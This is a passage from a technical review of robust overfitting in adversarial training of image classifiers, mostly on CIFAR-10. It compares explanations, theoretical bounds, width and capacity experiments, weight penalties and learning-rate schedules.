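For the general case, Dong, Liu and Shang state a lower bound on the amount of noise, their Theorem 4.3. It concerns an ideal attacker who knows the true class probabilities and takes one step of length ε in the direction that lowers the probability of the labelled class fastest. With probability at least 1 − δ,

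$$p_e(\mathcal{D}')\ \ge\ \frac{(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{2L}\,\varepsilon\;-\;\frac{\sigma_M}{4}\,\varepsilon^2\;-\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

- p_e(𝒟′) is the share of images in the perturbed training set 𝒟′ whose copied label differs from the true one.
- q is the quality of the clean training set, the average true probability of the labels on its images. It equals 1 if no clean image is ambiguous.
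- L is the local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the probability of the labelled class can change as the pixels change.
- σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability within distance ε of the image (the extreme eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives).
- N is the number of training images, and δ is here the accepted chance that the bound fails, not a perturbation.

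The first term estimates how far the probability of the labelled class falls when the attacker changes the image to lower it. If this probability starts below 1, it is not at its maximum, so it has some slope, which is steeper for more ambiguous images. The second term allows for the slope flattening out as the image changes further, and the third allows for chance in a finite training set.

### What the bound can establish

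A lower bound only rules out noise below a certain level, so it cannot show that noise vanishes at small budgets. At small ε it rules out nothing, because with 50,000 images and δ = 0.05 the third term is about 0.006, and the right-hand side is negative until the first two terms together exceed 0.6 percentage points. The missing half of the argument can come directly from the Lipschitz assumption. If the class probabilities cannot change faster than a fixed rate, the mismatch between label and picture shrinks at least in proportion to ε. This gives the expected result at small budgets without the theorem, provided that labels disagree no more often than the mismatch requires.

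At large ε the bound fails for a different reason. Leaving out the third term, write a for (1 − q)σ_m/L, so that the bound is aε/2 − σ_Mε²/4. Its derivative, a/2 − σ_Mε/2, is zero at

$$\varepsilon^{*}=\frac{a}{\sigma_M}=\frac{(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{L\,\sigma_M}$$

where the bound reaches its maximum of a²/(4σ_M). It returns to zero at 2ε* and is negative from there on, which permits any amount of noise, including none. The curve rises and falls, much as the decline in percentage points does when the budget grows past 8/255 or 10/255, but the resemblance means nothing. Past ε*, the guarantee gets weaker, and the noise itself may well keep growing. Nobody knows the true class probabilities of CIFAR-10 images, so nobody can work out where ε* lies in units of 1/255.

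For the ℓ∞ norm, the appendix multiplies the ε² term by √d, where d is the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, which makes the informative range of budgets 55 times narrower. However, the norm inequality that the proof cites gives a factor of d, or 3,072, once the length of the perturbation is squared.

The proof also conflicts with one of its own assumptions. The theorem requires σ_m to be positive, so the probability of the labelled class must curve upwards everywhere within distance ε of the image. To show that the image lies on a slope, the proof finds the nearest input at which this probability equals 1 and applies the curvature bound between the two points. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so it is at a maximum at that input, and no smooth function curves upwards at a maximum. The assumption is therefore false if the input lies within distance ε of the image, and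 does not cover the whole path between them if it lies farther away.

One repair would be to assume that the probability is concave along the whole path and to interpret σ_m as the minimum magnitude of its curvature. The slope would then steepen as the attacker descends, the ε² term would change sign, and the bound would no longer decrease at large ε.

Dong, Liu and Shang extend the result to attacks computed on a trained network, as is done in practice. The extended bound subtracts an allowance for the network's errors in estimating the true probabilities. By the inequalities in the proof, the gain per unit of ε is at most half the network's Lipschitz constant and the allowance is at least twice that constant, so the bound is negative at every budget.

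### Experiments with fixed images and better images

Since the theorem guarantees so little, the case for label noise depends on experiments. Dong, Liu and Shang used an early-stopped robust network to perturb images once with an attack, before training began. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, for 1,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. The new network overfitted, but ordinary training on clean or Gaussian-noised images did not cause overfitting. This kind of overfitting therefore needs neither an attack that adapts to the network nor a cut in the learning rate. However, the new network was not trained for robustness, so its overfitting is only analogous to the decline in robust accuracy.

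Dong, Liu and Shang take the Gaussian result to mean that a perturbation causes overfitting only if it distorts the true class probabilities. This assumes that Gaussian noise does not distort them. But at the strength they used, 80/255 or almost a third of the pixel range, noise hides a lot of detail in such small pictures, making them much harder to classify and presumably more ambiguous. The clearer difference is that an attack pushes a picture towards a particular wrong class, whereas random noise does not.

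In another experiment, Dong, Liu and Shang trained ten robust networks and measured the quality of each CIFAR-10 training image by the average probability the networks gave to its correct class, with no attack. They then ran PGD training at 8/255 on only the highest-scoring images, and robust overfitting weakened as the quality rose. This is consistent with the factor 1 − q in the theorem. But images that robust networks classify with confidence are also easy, so the result equally supports the view that hard images cause the decline.

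Changing the labels is a more direct test. When Dong, Liu and Shang replaced the copied labels with the calibrated predictions of a robust network, the gap on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack shrank from 5.9 points to 0.25. This is good evidence that fitting the copied labels with full confidence does harm, but it does not show that the harm comes from a shift in the true probabilities, because softer labels also keep the network from fitting its training images so closely.

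### Hard images or easy ones

Dong and colleagues argue that robust accuracy declines once the network memorizes certain hard training images. The usual one-hot label gives one class a probability of 100%. That may suit most perturbed images, but some clean images already lie close to the boundary between two classes, and after an attack they should no longer be labeled with certainty.

Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds to show that hardness is a property of the images. They ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.85, so, ties aside, the networks put about 92% of image pairs in the same order. Networks of different architectures also agreed closely. These results establish that some images are consistently hard, but they don't establish that memorizing those images lowers test accuracy.

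Yu and colleagues tested that by training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without the images whose loss under attack fell within a chosen range. Robust accuracy no longer declined when they removed the small-loss images, but it declined much as before when they removed the large-loss ones. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a WRN-34-10, and under an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. They concluded that the decline comes from images that the attack is no longer strong enough to make difficult.

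Two details complicate this result. Yu and colleagues left out the small-loss images from the start of training, but left out the large-loss images only from about epoch 100, to keep the optimization stable. The network had already trained on the hard images for half the run by then. They also dropped small-loss images batch by batch, so an image stopped influencing the weights whenever its loss fell below the threshold. This removes any pressure to fit an image closely. It also interferes with the continued fall in robust training loss, which is one of the conditions for robust overfitting, so it would probably prevent robust overfitting under almost any explanation.

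A further experiment by Yu and colleagues narrows the disagreement. They separated the images that already had a small loss before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 from those that reached a small loss only afterwards. The second group caused most of the decline. These images had a larger loss earlier, so Dong and colleagues could describe them as hard images that the network has since memorized. The role of the images that still have a large loss at epoch 100 remains in dispute, but if the ablation is right, the decline can occur without them.

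Dong and colleagues, however, nearly eliminated the gap with co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each selects images for the other. Each network picks the images that seem correctly labelled, which in practice are those with a small loss. On CIFAR-10 under PGD-10, this reduced the gap from 7.7 points to 0.75, while the best robust accuracy fell only from 52.6% to 51.3%. The other study also discarded large-loss images, but this hardly affected the decline. Having a second network make the selection may explain the difference, but neither study isolates the reason.

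Small budgets are also a problem for the small-loss account. At these budgets, most attacked training images have a small loss, yet robust accuracy holds, so a small loss can't be harmful in itself. Yu and colleagues therefore limit their claim to strong attacks, where a small loss doesn't match the attack's strength. They do not explain why the same loss would be harmful at 8/255 but not at 2/255.

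### Features that the network misreads or forgets

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a mechanism that could fill this gap. It relies on non-robust features, patterns that help to predict a class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose an attack gives a training picture of a cat some non-robust features of a dog. Early in training, the network gets such pictures wrong. After the learning rate drops, it can make finer adjustments and memorizes the picture, including its dog features, as a cat. It has then learned that certain dog features indicate a cat. An attacker can make it classify a test picture of a dog as a cat by strengthening dog features that the picture already has.

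If this mechanism is right, a network that often mistakes attacked training cats for dogs before the learning rate drops should more often mistake attacked test dogs for cats afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of error across all pairs of classes and found a correlation that grew steadily after the drop. In a run without a drop, the correlation stayed close to zero.

An image with dog features and the label "cat" resembles what Dong, Liu and Shang call implicit label noise. Wang, Li and colleagues reject explanations based on memorized labels and double descent because these do not show why ordinary training hardly overfits. This objection is weak against implicit label noise, which arises only when images are perturbed. Wang, Li and colleagues instead emphasize a contest between attacker and network, in which a lower learning rate gives the network an advantage. But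 overfitting also occurred on the fixed set of perturbed images, with no attacker during training and a constant learning rate. This suggests that the mislearned features matter more than the contest.

Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the network stops using useful features instead of learning misleading ones. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel helps the network rule out birds and frogs but also raises the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car. With one-hot labels, that adds to the loss. Early in training, shared features like wheels lower the loss more than they raise it. Once the robust training loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on these features, which makes the network less robust on new images.

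To measure reliance on shared features, they recorded how much each internal feature contributes to the correct class's score, averaged this over the attacked test images of each class, and computed the similarity between each pair of classes. Their measure is the sum of the positive similarities, which can be at most 90 for ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, it was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and 9.0 at the end of training. At 16/255, it was 14.4, 17.5 and 8.4, so the network had learned fewer shared features and lost fewer. At 2/255, the most robust and last checkpoints hardly differed.

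The score and robust accuracy fall together, but this does not establish that one causes the other. To argue for causation, Wei and colleagues use a simple linear model with three classes, in which each class has its own feature and each pair of classes shares another. Adversarial training gives the shared features a positive weight below a certain perturbation budget and zero weight above it, even though a positive weight would always make the correct answer more likely under attack.

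This model explains why a larger budget discourages shared features, but it leaves out overfitting, because its loss is an average over the whole population of images and there is no training set to overfit. By contrast, *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the error from a finite training sample as a primary factor in robust overfitting. The linear model also describes only the result of training, not a network that first learns the shared features and later drops them.

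*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* gives some reason to doubt the forgetting. It finds that the test images that lose their robustness are still classified correctly when not attacked, and concludes that overfitting does not erase the features of the clean image. The two findings may still be compatible, because a network that has stopped using wheels can recognize an unaltered car by its roof and yet be easier to fool.

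### When a close fit does no harm

The regimes in a theory of vision transformers offer another view of the perturbation budget. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and weights them using a mechanism called attention. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse when a simplified two-layer version can fit all its perturbed training data and still be robust on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting.

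In their model of the data, each image belongs to one of two classes. One patch contains a signal of length ‖μ‖ that identifies the class, and the other patches contain random noise unrelated to it. The attacker can move every patch by a distance of up to τ, and the outcome depends on how τ compares with the signal:

- **Small budgets**, up to the order of ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the attention layer. Attention learns to favour the signal patch, almost as it would without an attack.
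- **Moderate budgets**, from there up to the order of ‖μ‖. Attention stays spread evenly over the patches, so the transformer behaves like a linear model. If there are M patches, training takes M times as long, and it needs a stronger signal or more data.
- **Large budgets**, from ‖μ‖ upwards. The attacker can erase the signal, and every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25%.

At small and moderate budgets, the robust training loss approaches zero, and the robust test error is at most

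$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1-\tau/\lVert\mu\rVert\big)^2\Big)$$

where C is a constant, d is the number of values in a patch and SNR is the length of the signal relative to that of the noise. The bound gets worse quickly as the budget grows. At τ = ‖μ‖/2, the exponent is a quarter of what it is at τ = 0, so a guaranteed error of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 10. The guarantee also requires the number of training images times SNR² to be large enough. In simulations with 2 to 22 training examples, Zhang, Ding and colleagues found that this product separated high from low test accuracy, as the theory implies.

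The theory bounds the error at the end of training but does not compare it with the error at earlier checkpoints. If the final robust error is tiny, robustness can't have declined much during training, but a large final error can occur with or without a decline. PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 ends with a robust error of more than 50%, which is far from benign. Nobody can measure ‖μ‖ for real photographs either, so the boundaries between the regimes have no known values in units of 1/255.

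In *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured how the perturbation budget affects the two parts of a network's test error, bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of networks trained on different samples, and variance is how much those predictions differ. To estimate both, they split the training set in two and trained a network on each half. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, they tried budgets from 0 to 20/255.

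Bias grew steadily with the perturbation budget and made up most of the error. Variance grew at first, peaked near the robust interpolation threshold, and then shrank. This threshold was defined as the smallest budget at which the network misclassifies more than 2% of its attacked training images. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

Memorized noise should appear as variance, because different training sets contain different noise. The peak in variance therefore suggests how label noise could grow with the budget while its effect weakens, because a network can't overfit to noise it can't fit. Stopping at epoch 100 reduced the variance and slightly raised the bias, which also fits this explanation. However, the link to robust overfitting is indirect, because Yu, Yang and colleagues analysed errors on clean test images, and clean accuracy usually rises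 a little while robust accuracy falls.

They also compared two ways of adding Gaussian noise in training. Adding fresh noise to every batch produced the same peak in variance as adversarial training, while adding noise once, before training, made variance rise without a peak. They inferred that perturbations must keep changing during training to reproduce the behaviour of adversarial training. That may hold for the shape of the variance curve, but Dong, Liu and Shang caused overfitting with fixed adversarial images.

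### Small and very large budgets

The explanations differ most for the largest perturbations. In the table's last column, the entries for label noise, hard images and small-loss images are inferences from each explanation's mechanism.

| Account | Small budget | Very large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit label noise (Dong, Liu and Shang) | Labels still fit the images, so there is little or no decline | More noise and a larger decline, until the network can't fit the labels |
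| Memorized hard images (Dong and colleagues) | One-hot labels suit almost every image, so there is no decline | More unsuitable labels and a larger decline, until memorization fails |
| Small-loss images (Yu and colleagues) | Small losses are normal under a weak attack and do no harm | Few images reach a small loss, so the decline weakens |
| Misread non-robust features (Wang, Li and colleagues) | There are few such features to memorize, so the decline is slight or absent | The attack stays ahead of the network, so the decline weakens |
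| Forgotten shared features (Wei and colleagues) | The network keeps its shared features | The network learns fewer of them and has fewer to forget |
| Transformer theory (Zhang, Ding and colleagues) | A close fit is harmless if data and signal suffice | No classifier is robust, so there is little accuracy to lose |
| Bias and variance (Yu, Yang and colleagues) | Variance is low | Variance is low again, and bias is high |

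Wang, Li and colleagues tested budgets from 0 to 20/255 and found the largest decline in robust accuracy at about 10/255, which seems to favour the explanations in which robust overfitting weakens at large budgets. But the networks of Wei and colleagues lost a nearly constant share of their best robust accuracy between 8/255 and 16/255, so much of the weakening may be due to a lower peak. Robust accuracy on the training images at 12/255 and 16/255 would be better evidence. If networks still fit almost all their attacked training images at those budgets, they should lose a larger share of their peak than at 8/255 under the label-noise explanation, and a constant share would count against that explanation. If they no longer fit almost all of these images, a constant or shrinking share is compatible with every explanation in the table.

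## Model capacity: wider networks are more robust but still decline

On CIFAR-10, larger networks have higher robust accuracy both at its peak and at the end of training, but the decline between the two points hardly changes with network size. Larger networks might be expected to decline more, because a network's ability to fit its attacked training images depends on its size as well as on the perturbation budget. A network that is too small never reaches a low robust training loss, so it has little chance to overfit.

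Model size can refer to width, depth, parameter count or effective capacity. Width is the number of channels in each layer, and depth is the number of layers. The parameter count grows with both, but faster with width, because each convolution connects every incoming channel to every outgoing one. A WRN-28-k has about 0.36 million × k² parameters, which comes to 9 million at k = 5, 36 million at k = 10 and 146 million at k = 20. Going from 28 to 34 layers at k = 10 adds only about 10 million. Effective capacity is the range of functions that training can reach, and a strong penalty on the weights shrinks it without removing any parameters. The controlled experiments mostly vary width, so they provide little evidence about depth.

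### Why robust fitting takes more capacity

Ordinary fitting requires a network to give the right answer only at each training image, while robust interpolation requires it everywhere in a region around the image. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) compared the two tasks in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* using the VC-dimension, the largest number of points to which a class of functions can give every possible combination of two labels. They considered classes of functions that can fit any n training points in d dimensions with any labels, provided the points are all more than 2δ apart, where δ is the attack's ℓ2 budget.

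A four-layer network with a parameter count proportional to n is enough for ordinary fitting, and its VC-dimension is at most of order n log n. Robust fitting requires a VC-dimension at least of order nd.

A geometric argument explains the factor d. Two balls of radius δ almost touch, and a tight cluster of d points in general position lies around the gap. For any division of the cluster into two groups, the balls can be placed so that each contains one group. A class that can label any two such balls correctly can therefore give the d points every combination of labels. n balls form n/2 pairs, so the class can do this for about nd/2 points.

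On CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million and n log n is about half a million. Both bounds omit constant factors, so these figures only indicate that the difference is large. The higher requirement also covers the worst case, where the balls nearly touch and the labels are arbitrary, whereas real images of different classes usually lie much farther apart than an attack can reach. Common networks seem to have more than enough capacity. A network's VC-dimension grows at least roughly with its number of layers times its number of parameters, a product of about a billion for a WRN-28-10, and this network can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images. The bound also doesn't depend on δ, so it can't explain why small budgets are easier to fit.

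Gao and colleagues also proved that adversarial training brings a sufficiently wide network to a low training loss under the attack used in training. They noted that extra capacity seems to improve robust performance on new data much less than it improves the training loss.

### The law of robustness

A related theorem, which Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke published in 2021, concerns smoothness. If a model has a small Lipschitz constant L, a small perturbation has little effect on its output. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise should allow. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

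$$L\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A smooth fit therefore needs at least about nd parameters, far more than the n or so that suffice for an ordinary fit. Doubling a network's width quadruples p and halves the lower bound on L. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which roughly means that a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped this assumption in a 2023 extension and found that L must be at least of order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the more general bound is of almost no practical use there.

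Both results concern the fit to the training data. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new data, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared loss. Let σ² be the label noise that no predictor can remove, R the clean training loss and ρ the perturbation budget. The test loss under attack is at least σ². The attack can move the model's output by at most Lρ, so the training loss under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². Subtracting gives

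$$\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

A smooth model that fits the noise must therefore have a robust generalization gap. With a perfect training fit, σ² = 0.25 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24.

More and colleagues then work out how large L must be for such a gap to be possible. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the answer is again of order n^(1/d). When they consider only functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on ρ. It weakens as ρ grows because the gap guaranteed by the inequality above shrinks, so the weaker bound does not mean that large perturbations are easier to handle.

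This local bound is informative only when n^(−1/d) is small. For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, so the bound would be vacuous unless its constant were below about one half, and the constants in the proof appear to be much larger. The bound does not depend directly on the parameter count, so the 2026 result does not show how wide a network should be. The result also concerns the robust generalization gap, not the decline in test accuracy.

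### The width sweep

Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10, all with the same recipe. Width 20 was the largest their hardware could run.

| Width | Parameters | Highest robust accuracy | Last five epochs | Best-final gap | Gap as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 million | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 14% |
| 20 | 146 million | 58.2% | 51.2% | 7.0 | 12% |

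*Robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, from Rice and colleagues. The parameter counts and the last column are calculated.*

Doubling the width, which quadrupled the number of parameters, raised peak accuracy by 1.4 points and final accuracy by 2.6, so the gap between them narrowed by 1.2 points. The wider network still finished 5.6 points below the narrower one's peak, so stopping at the right epoch improved accuracy far more than doubling the width. These are single runs, but in repeated runs of a ResNet-18 the gap had a standard deviation of only about 0.26 points under AutoAttack. If wide networks vary as little, the narrowing is probably real.

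As width increased, final accuracy rose, dipped near width 5 and then rose again, a pattern called model-wise double descent. In ordinary training, the dip typically comes where the network is just large enough to fit its training set. The usual explanation is that such a network can fit all the examples in only a few ways, and its fit tends to be erratic between them, while a larger network can have a smoother fit.

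In the robust sweep, the dip came well before the network was wide enough to fit all its attacked training images (robust interpolation), so the usual explanation does not directly apply. Dong, Liu and Shang suggest that implicit label noise increases the variance of a network's predictions and that a larger network may be needed to reduce that variance. This could explain the improvement at large widths, but they did not test it.

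Peak accuracy kept improving as the networks got wider, so the gap between peak and final accuracy must have widened where final accuracy dipped. Beyond the dip, both improved, and the gap narrowed between widths 10 and 20.

Rice and colleagues conclude that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena. Longer training and a larger network can both be seen as adding complexity, but in their runs longer training lowered robust test accuracy at every width, while a larger network generally raised it. The separation is less clear in much longer runs, where Dong, Liu and Shang found that width affects whether robust accuracy declines and whether it later recovers.

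### Other architectures

If small networks can't overfit and the gap narrows slightly at large widths, the gap should grow with capacity at first and then level off. Dong, Liu and Shang's AutoAttack results for four networks on CIFAR-10 seem to follow this pattern.

| Network | Approximate parameters | Best-final gap |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 20 million | 3.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 5.9 |
| WRN-28-5 | 9 million | 7.0 |
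| WRN-34-10 | 46 million | 6.3 |

*AutoAttack at 8/255, from Dong, Liu and Shang. The parameter counts are calculated for the usual CIFAR versions of each network.*

The parameter counts do not fit the pattern. VGG-19 has the smallest gap but about twice as many parameters as ResNet-18 or WRN-28-5. It is also an older design without the shortcut connections that let signals skip layers in a ResNet, so its small gap may have nothing to do with capacity. Among the other three, WRN-28-5 has the fewest parameters and the largest gap. The gaps of the two Wide ResNets differ by only 0.7 points, about twice the expected run-to-run variation in that difference.

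Yu and colleagues' paired runs are more useful because they repeat the same comparison six times. Their WRN-34-10 has about four times as many parameters as their PreAct ResNet-18. The WRN-34-10's gap under PGD-20 was smaller in four of the six pairs, by 1.8 to 3.2 points, and larger in the other two by no more than 0.4 points. The gap therefore shows no sign of growing as networks get larger than a ResNet-18, and it may shrink. It plausibly grows with size among much smaller networks, but these comparisons don't test that.

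### Wider networks and perturbation stability

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, questioned whether width helps as much as people assume. A robust prediction is both correct and stable under attack, so they measured clean accuracy and perturbation stability, the share of images whose prediction does not change under attack, whether or not it is correct.

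The experiments used 34-layer Wide ResNets trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, with a learning rate schedule designed to avoid the late decline in robustness. TRADES penalizes predictions that change when the input is perturbed. The strength of this penalty is λ, which the original TRADES paper set to 6.

| Width | Clean accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust accuracy, best λ |
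|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

*Averages over three runs by Wu and colleagues, PGD-20 at 8/255.*

At λ = 6, stability fell as width increased, and robust accuracy was no better at width 10 than at width 5. When λ was tuned separately for each width, the widest network was the most robust. Practitioners had often tuned λ on a small network and reused it on a large one, which understated how robust the large one could be.

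The same adjustment helped PGD training, which Wu and colleagues wrote as the clean loss plus λ times the increase in loss caused by the attack. Ordinary PGD training has λ = 1. Raising λ to 2 increased the width-10 network's robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78%, a gain of 5.7 points, compared with 2.1 points from widening the network tenfold at λ = 1. They tried no value above 2, so the best λ for this network may be higher.

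Stability also counts wrong answers that do not change under attack, so a network can be less stable without being less robust. At λ = 6, the width-1 network kept the same wrong answer under attack on 21.5% of test images, compared with 13.1% for the width-10 network. This difference more than accounts for the 2.1-point fall in stability. Among the images that each network classified correctly, 62.7% stayed correct under attack at width 1 and 63.8% at width 10. For PGD training at λ = 1, however, this share fell from 62.1% to 58.5%, so the wider network was more fragile even on images it classified correctly.

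To explain the effect, Wu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the depth. They take this to mean that wider networks are more sensitive. But an upper bound that rises with width does not show that the gradient itself rises. The proof also requires the weights to stay near their starting values and the perturbation budget to be below a constant divided by H⁶(log m)³. With 34 layers, H⁶ alone is about 1.5 billion. Better evidence comes from their measurements during TRADES training, where the largest gradients found along the attack's path were generally larger in wider networks.

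The measurements describe the fit that training finds with a given λ, so they are consistent with the law of robustness, under which more parameters make a smoother fit possible. A wide network may be able to fit its data smoothly but need a stronger penalty to do so.

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, Width Adjusted Regularization, avoids a separate search for each width. It starts by tuning λ on a narrow network and recording the ratio ζ of the clean loss to the loss increase under attack. A wide network then adjusts its own λ during training to keep that ratio:

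$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(\lambda+0.1\,\big(\zeta-\ell_{\text{clean}}/\ell_{\text{increase}}\big),\ 0\Big)$$

If the attack raises the loss too much, the ratio falls below ζ and λ grows. A WRN-34-10 trained this way ended with a λ of 16.4 and 56.46% robust accuracy, about the same as after the manual search, and took 50 GPU hours instead of 192. Under AutoAttack it reached 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network of the same size.

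In TRADES runs with the original schedule, Wu and colleagues attribute the late fall in robust accuracy mainly to falling stability. This is close to a restatement, because if clean accuracy holds up while robust accuracy falls, more of the correct predictions must be changing under attack. It shows where the loss occurs but not why training causes it. The lower stability of wider networks, by contrast, was already visible in the training losses, so it is not a result of overfitting.

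### Whether attacks exaggerate the benefit of width

A wider network might also seem more robust because the attack fails for technical reasons. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a small convolutional network at several widths on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training. The network with 16 times the base width was 10.14 points more accurate than the narrowest under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, twice the usual budget. After they corrected the attack, the advantage fell to 0.41 points.

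Most of the overestimate came from vanishing gradients, which arose because wider networks tended to score the correct class much higher than the others. Lee and Chandrakasan restored a usable gradient by aiming the attack at the second most likely class. When computing gradients, they also used smooth approximations for parts of the network that are not differentiable everywhere.

Removing weights step by step from a large Wide ResNet trained without weight decay produced a similar illusion. Accuracy seemed to drop by more than 25 points under the standard attack, but it dropped by less than 1 point under the corrected attack.

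These networks had almost no real robustness, so the result does not directly apply to adversarial training. When Lee and Chandrakasan applied their corrections to an adversarially trained WRN-28, its accuracy under PGD at 4/255 fell only from 65.58% to 64.82%.

The TRADES networks of Wu and colleagues show the opposite bias, with a smaller gain from width under PGD than under three other attacks. At λ = 6, going from width 1 to width 10 raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points under PGD, 9.1 points under C&W, and 8.4 points under both FAB and Square Attack. Width 5 did slightly better than width 10 under PGD, but width 10 was ahead by 0.6 to 0.9 points under the other three attacks. The benefit of width is therefore real for adversarially trained networks, and PGD may understate it.

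### Weight penalties as limits on capacity

Penalizing large weights limits what a network can learn without changing its width, depth or parameter count. Rice and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two such penalties. The ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which pushes many weights to zero. The ℓ2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights.

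Across four strengths of the ℓ1 penalty, each ten times the one before, robust accuracy clearly declined at the two weaker settings but not at the two stronger ones, where it stayed low. The ℓ2 penalty behaved the same way. Accuracy still declined at a strength of 0.05, a hundred times the common value of 0.0005, but not at 0.5.

Even with the best ℓ1 and ℓ2 settings, final robust accuracy was below the 53.1% that early stopping achieved with a validation set. The best ℓ1 setting peaked at 51.4% and fell 4.4 points to 47.0%. The best ℓ2 setting peaked at 53.6%. Rice and colleagues print two different final accuracies for it, 44.8% and 48.6%, but their stated gap of 8.8 points fits only the lower one. The ℓ2 penalty therefore changed the peak and the decline little, while the ℓ1 penalty reduced the decline but lowered the peak by about 2 points.

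Robust overfitting thus depends on what a network can fit under its training constraints, which its number of parameters predicts poorly. No penalty strength tested prevented the harmful late fitting without also limiting useful learning, which suggests that a network uses much of the same capacity for both. Extra width, by contrast, raises both peak and final accuracy, but most of the decline remains.

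## How the learning rate schedule and the number of epochs shape the decline

In the reference run on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaks just after epoch 100, when the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and then falls for the rest of the run. Experiments that vary the learning rate and the length of the run separately suggest that the low rate in the second half is the main cause of the decline, although a network also has to train at that rate for enough epochs before the decline shows.

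### Why the decline follows the first cut

Wang, Li and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When they kept the learning rate at 0.1, robust test accuracy did not decline, even over 1,000 epochs. When they cut the rate, it began to decline immediately, whichever epoch they chose.

The decline also grew steadily with the size of the cut in experiments that divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20. The figures below are for a running average of the network's weights, which raises the peak but does not stop the decline after a large cut.

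| Rate divided by | Rate after epoch 100 | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.077 | 56.43% | 56.23% | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.067 | 56.21% | 55.95% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 55.98% | 50.87% | 5.11 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 55.05% | 47.60% | 7.45 |

*Results of Wang, Li and colleagues, PGD-20 at 8/255. The second column follows from the starting rate of 0.1.*

At a constant learning rate of 0.1, robust accuracy on the training images also levels off, probably because the updates are too coarse for the network to fit individual perturbed images. One of the conditions for robust overfitting is therefore missing, since the network is no longer improving its fit.

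Wang, Li and colleagues collected perturbed training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards on them. Without a learning rate cut, the later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. After a cut, they classified most of them correctly, but this improvement did not carry over to attacked test images.

In another test, they added faint patterns of up to 4/255 to the training images, chosen to make the correct class easier to predict, and trained for ten more epochs from the epoch-100 checkpoint. Stronger patterns lowered robust test accuracy more, but the drop was much smaller if the learning rate stayed at 0.1. The low rate therefore seems to let the network learn details that don't hold up on new images. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' account, in which the network learns easy images first and memorizes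 the hard ones after the rate drops.

Robust overfitting appears to depend on the level of the learning rate rather than on a sudden change in it. Rice and colleagues started their SVHN runs at 0.01, a rate that CIFAR-10 runs reach only after the first cut. Robust accuracy on SVHN began to fall before any cut, and with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 it was falling after the ninth epoch. They suggest that these runs started below the rate at which robust overfitting sets in. Dong and colleagues also started at 0.01 on SVHN but lowered the rate smoothly over 80 epochs, and their network still lost 7.5 points under PGD-10.

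The SVHN and CIFAR-10 runs differ in more than learning rate, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. But Dong, Liu and Shang also found a decline on CIFAR-10 without cutting the learning rate, when they trained on 5,000 images with Adam at a constant 0.0001.

### Five schedules compared

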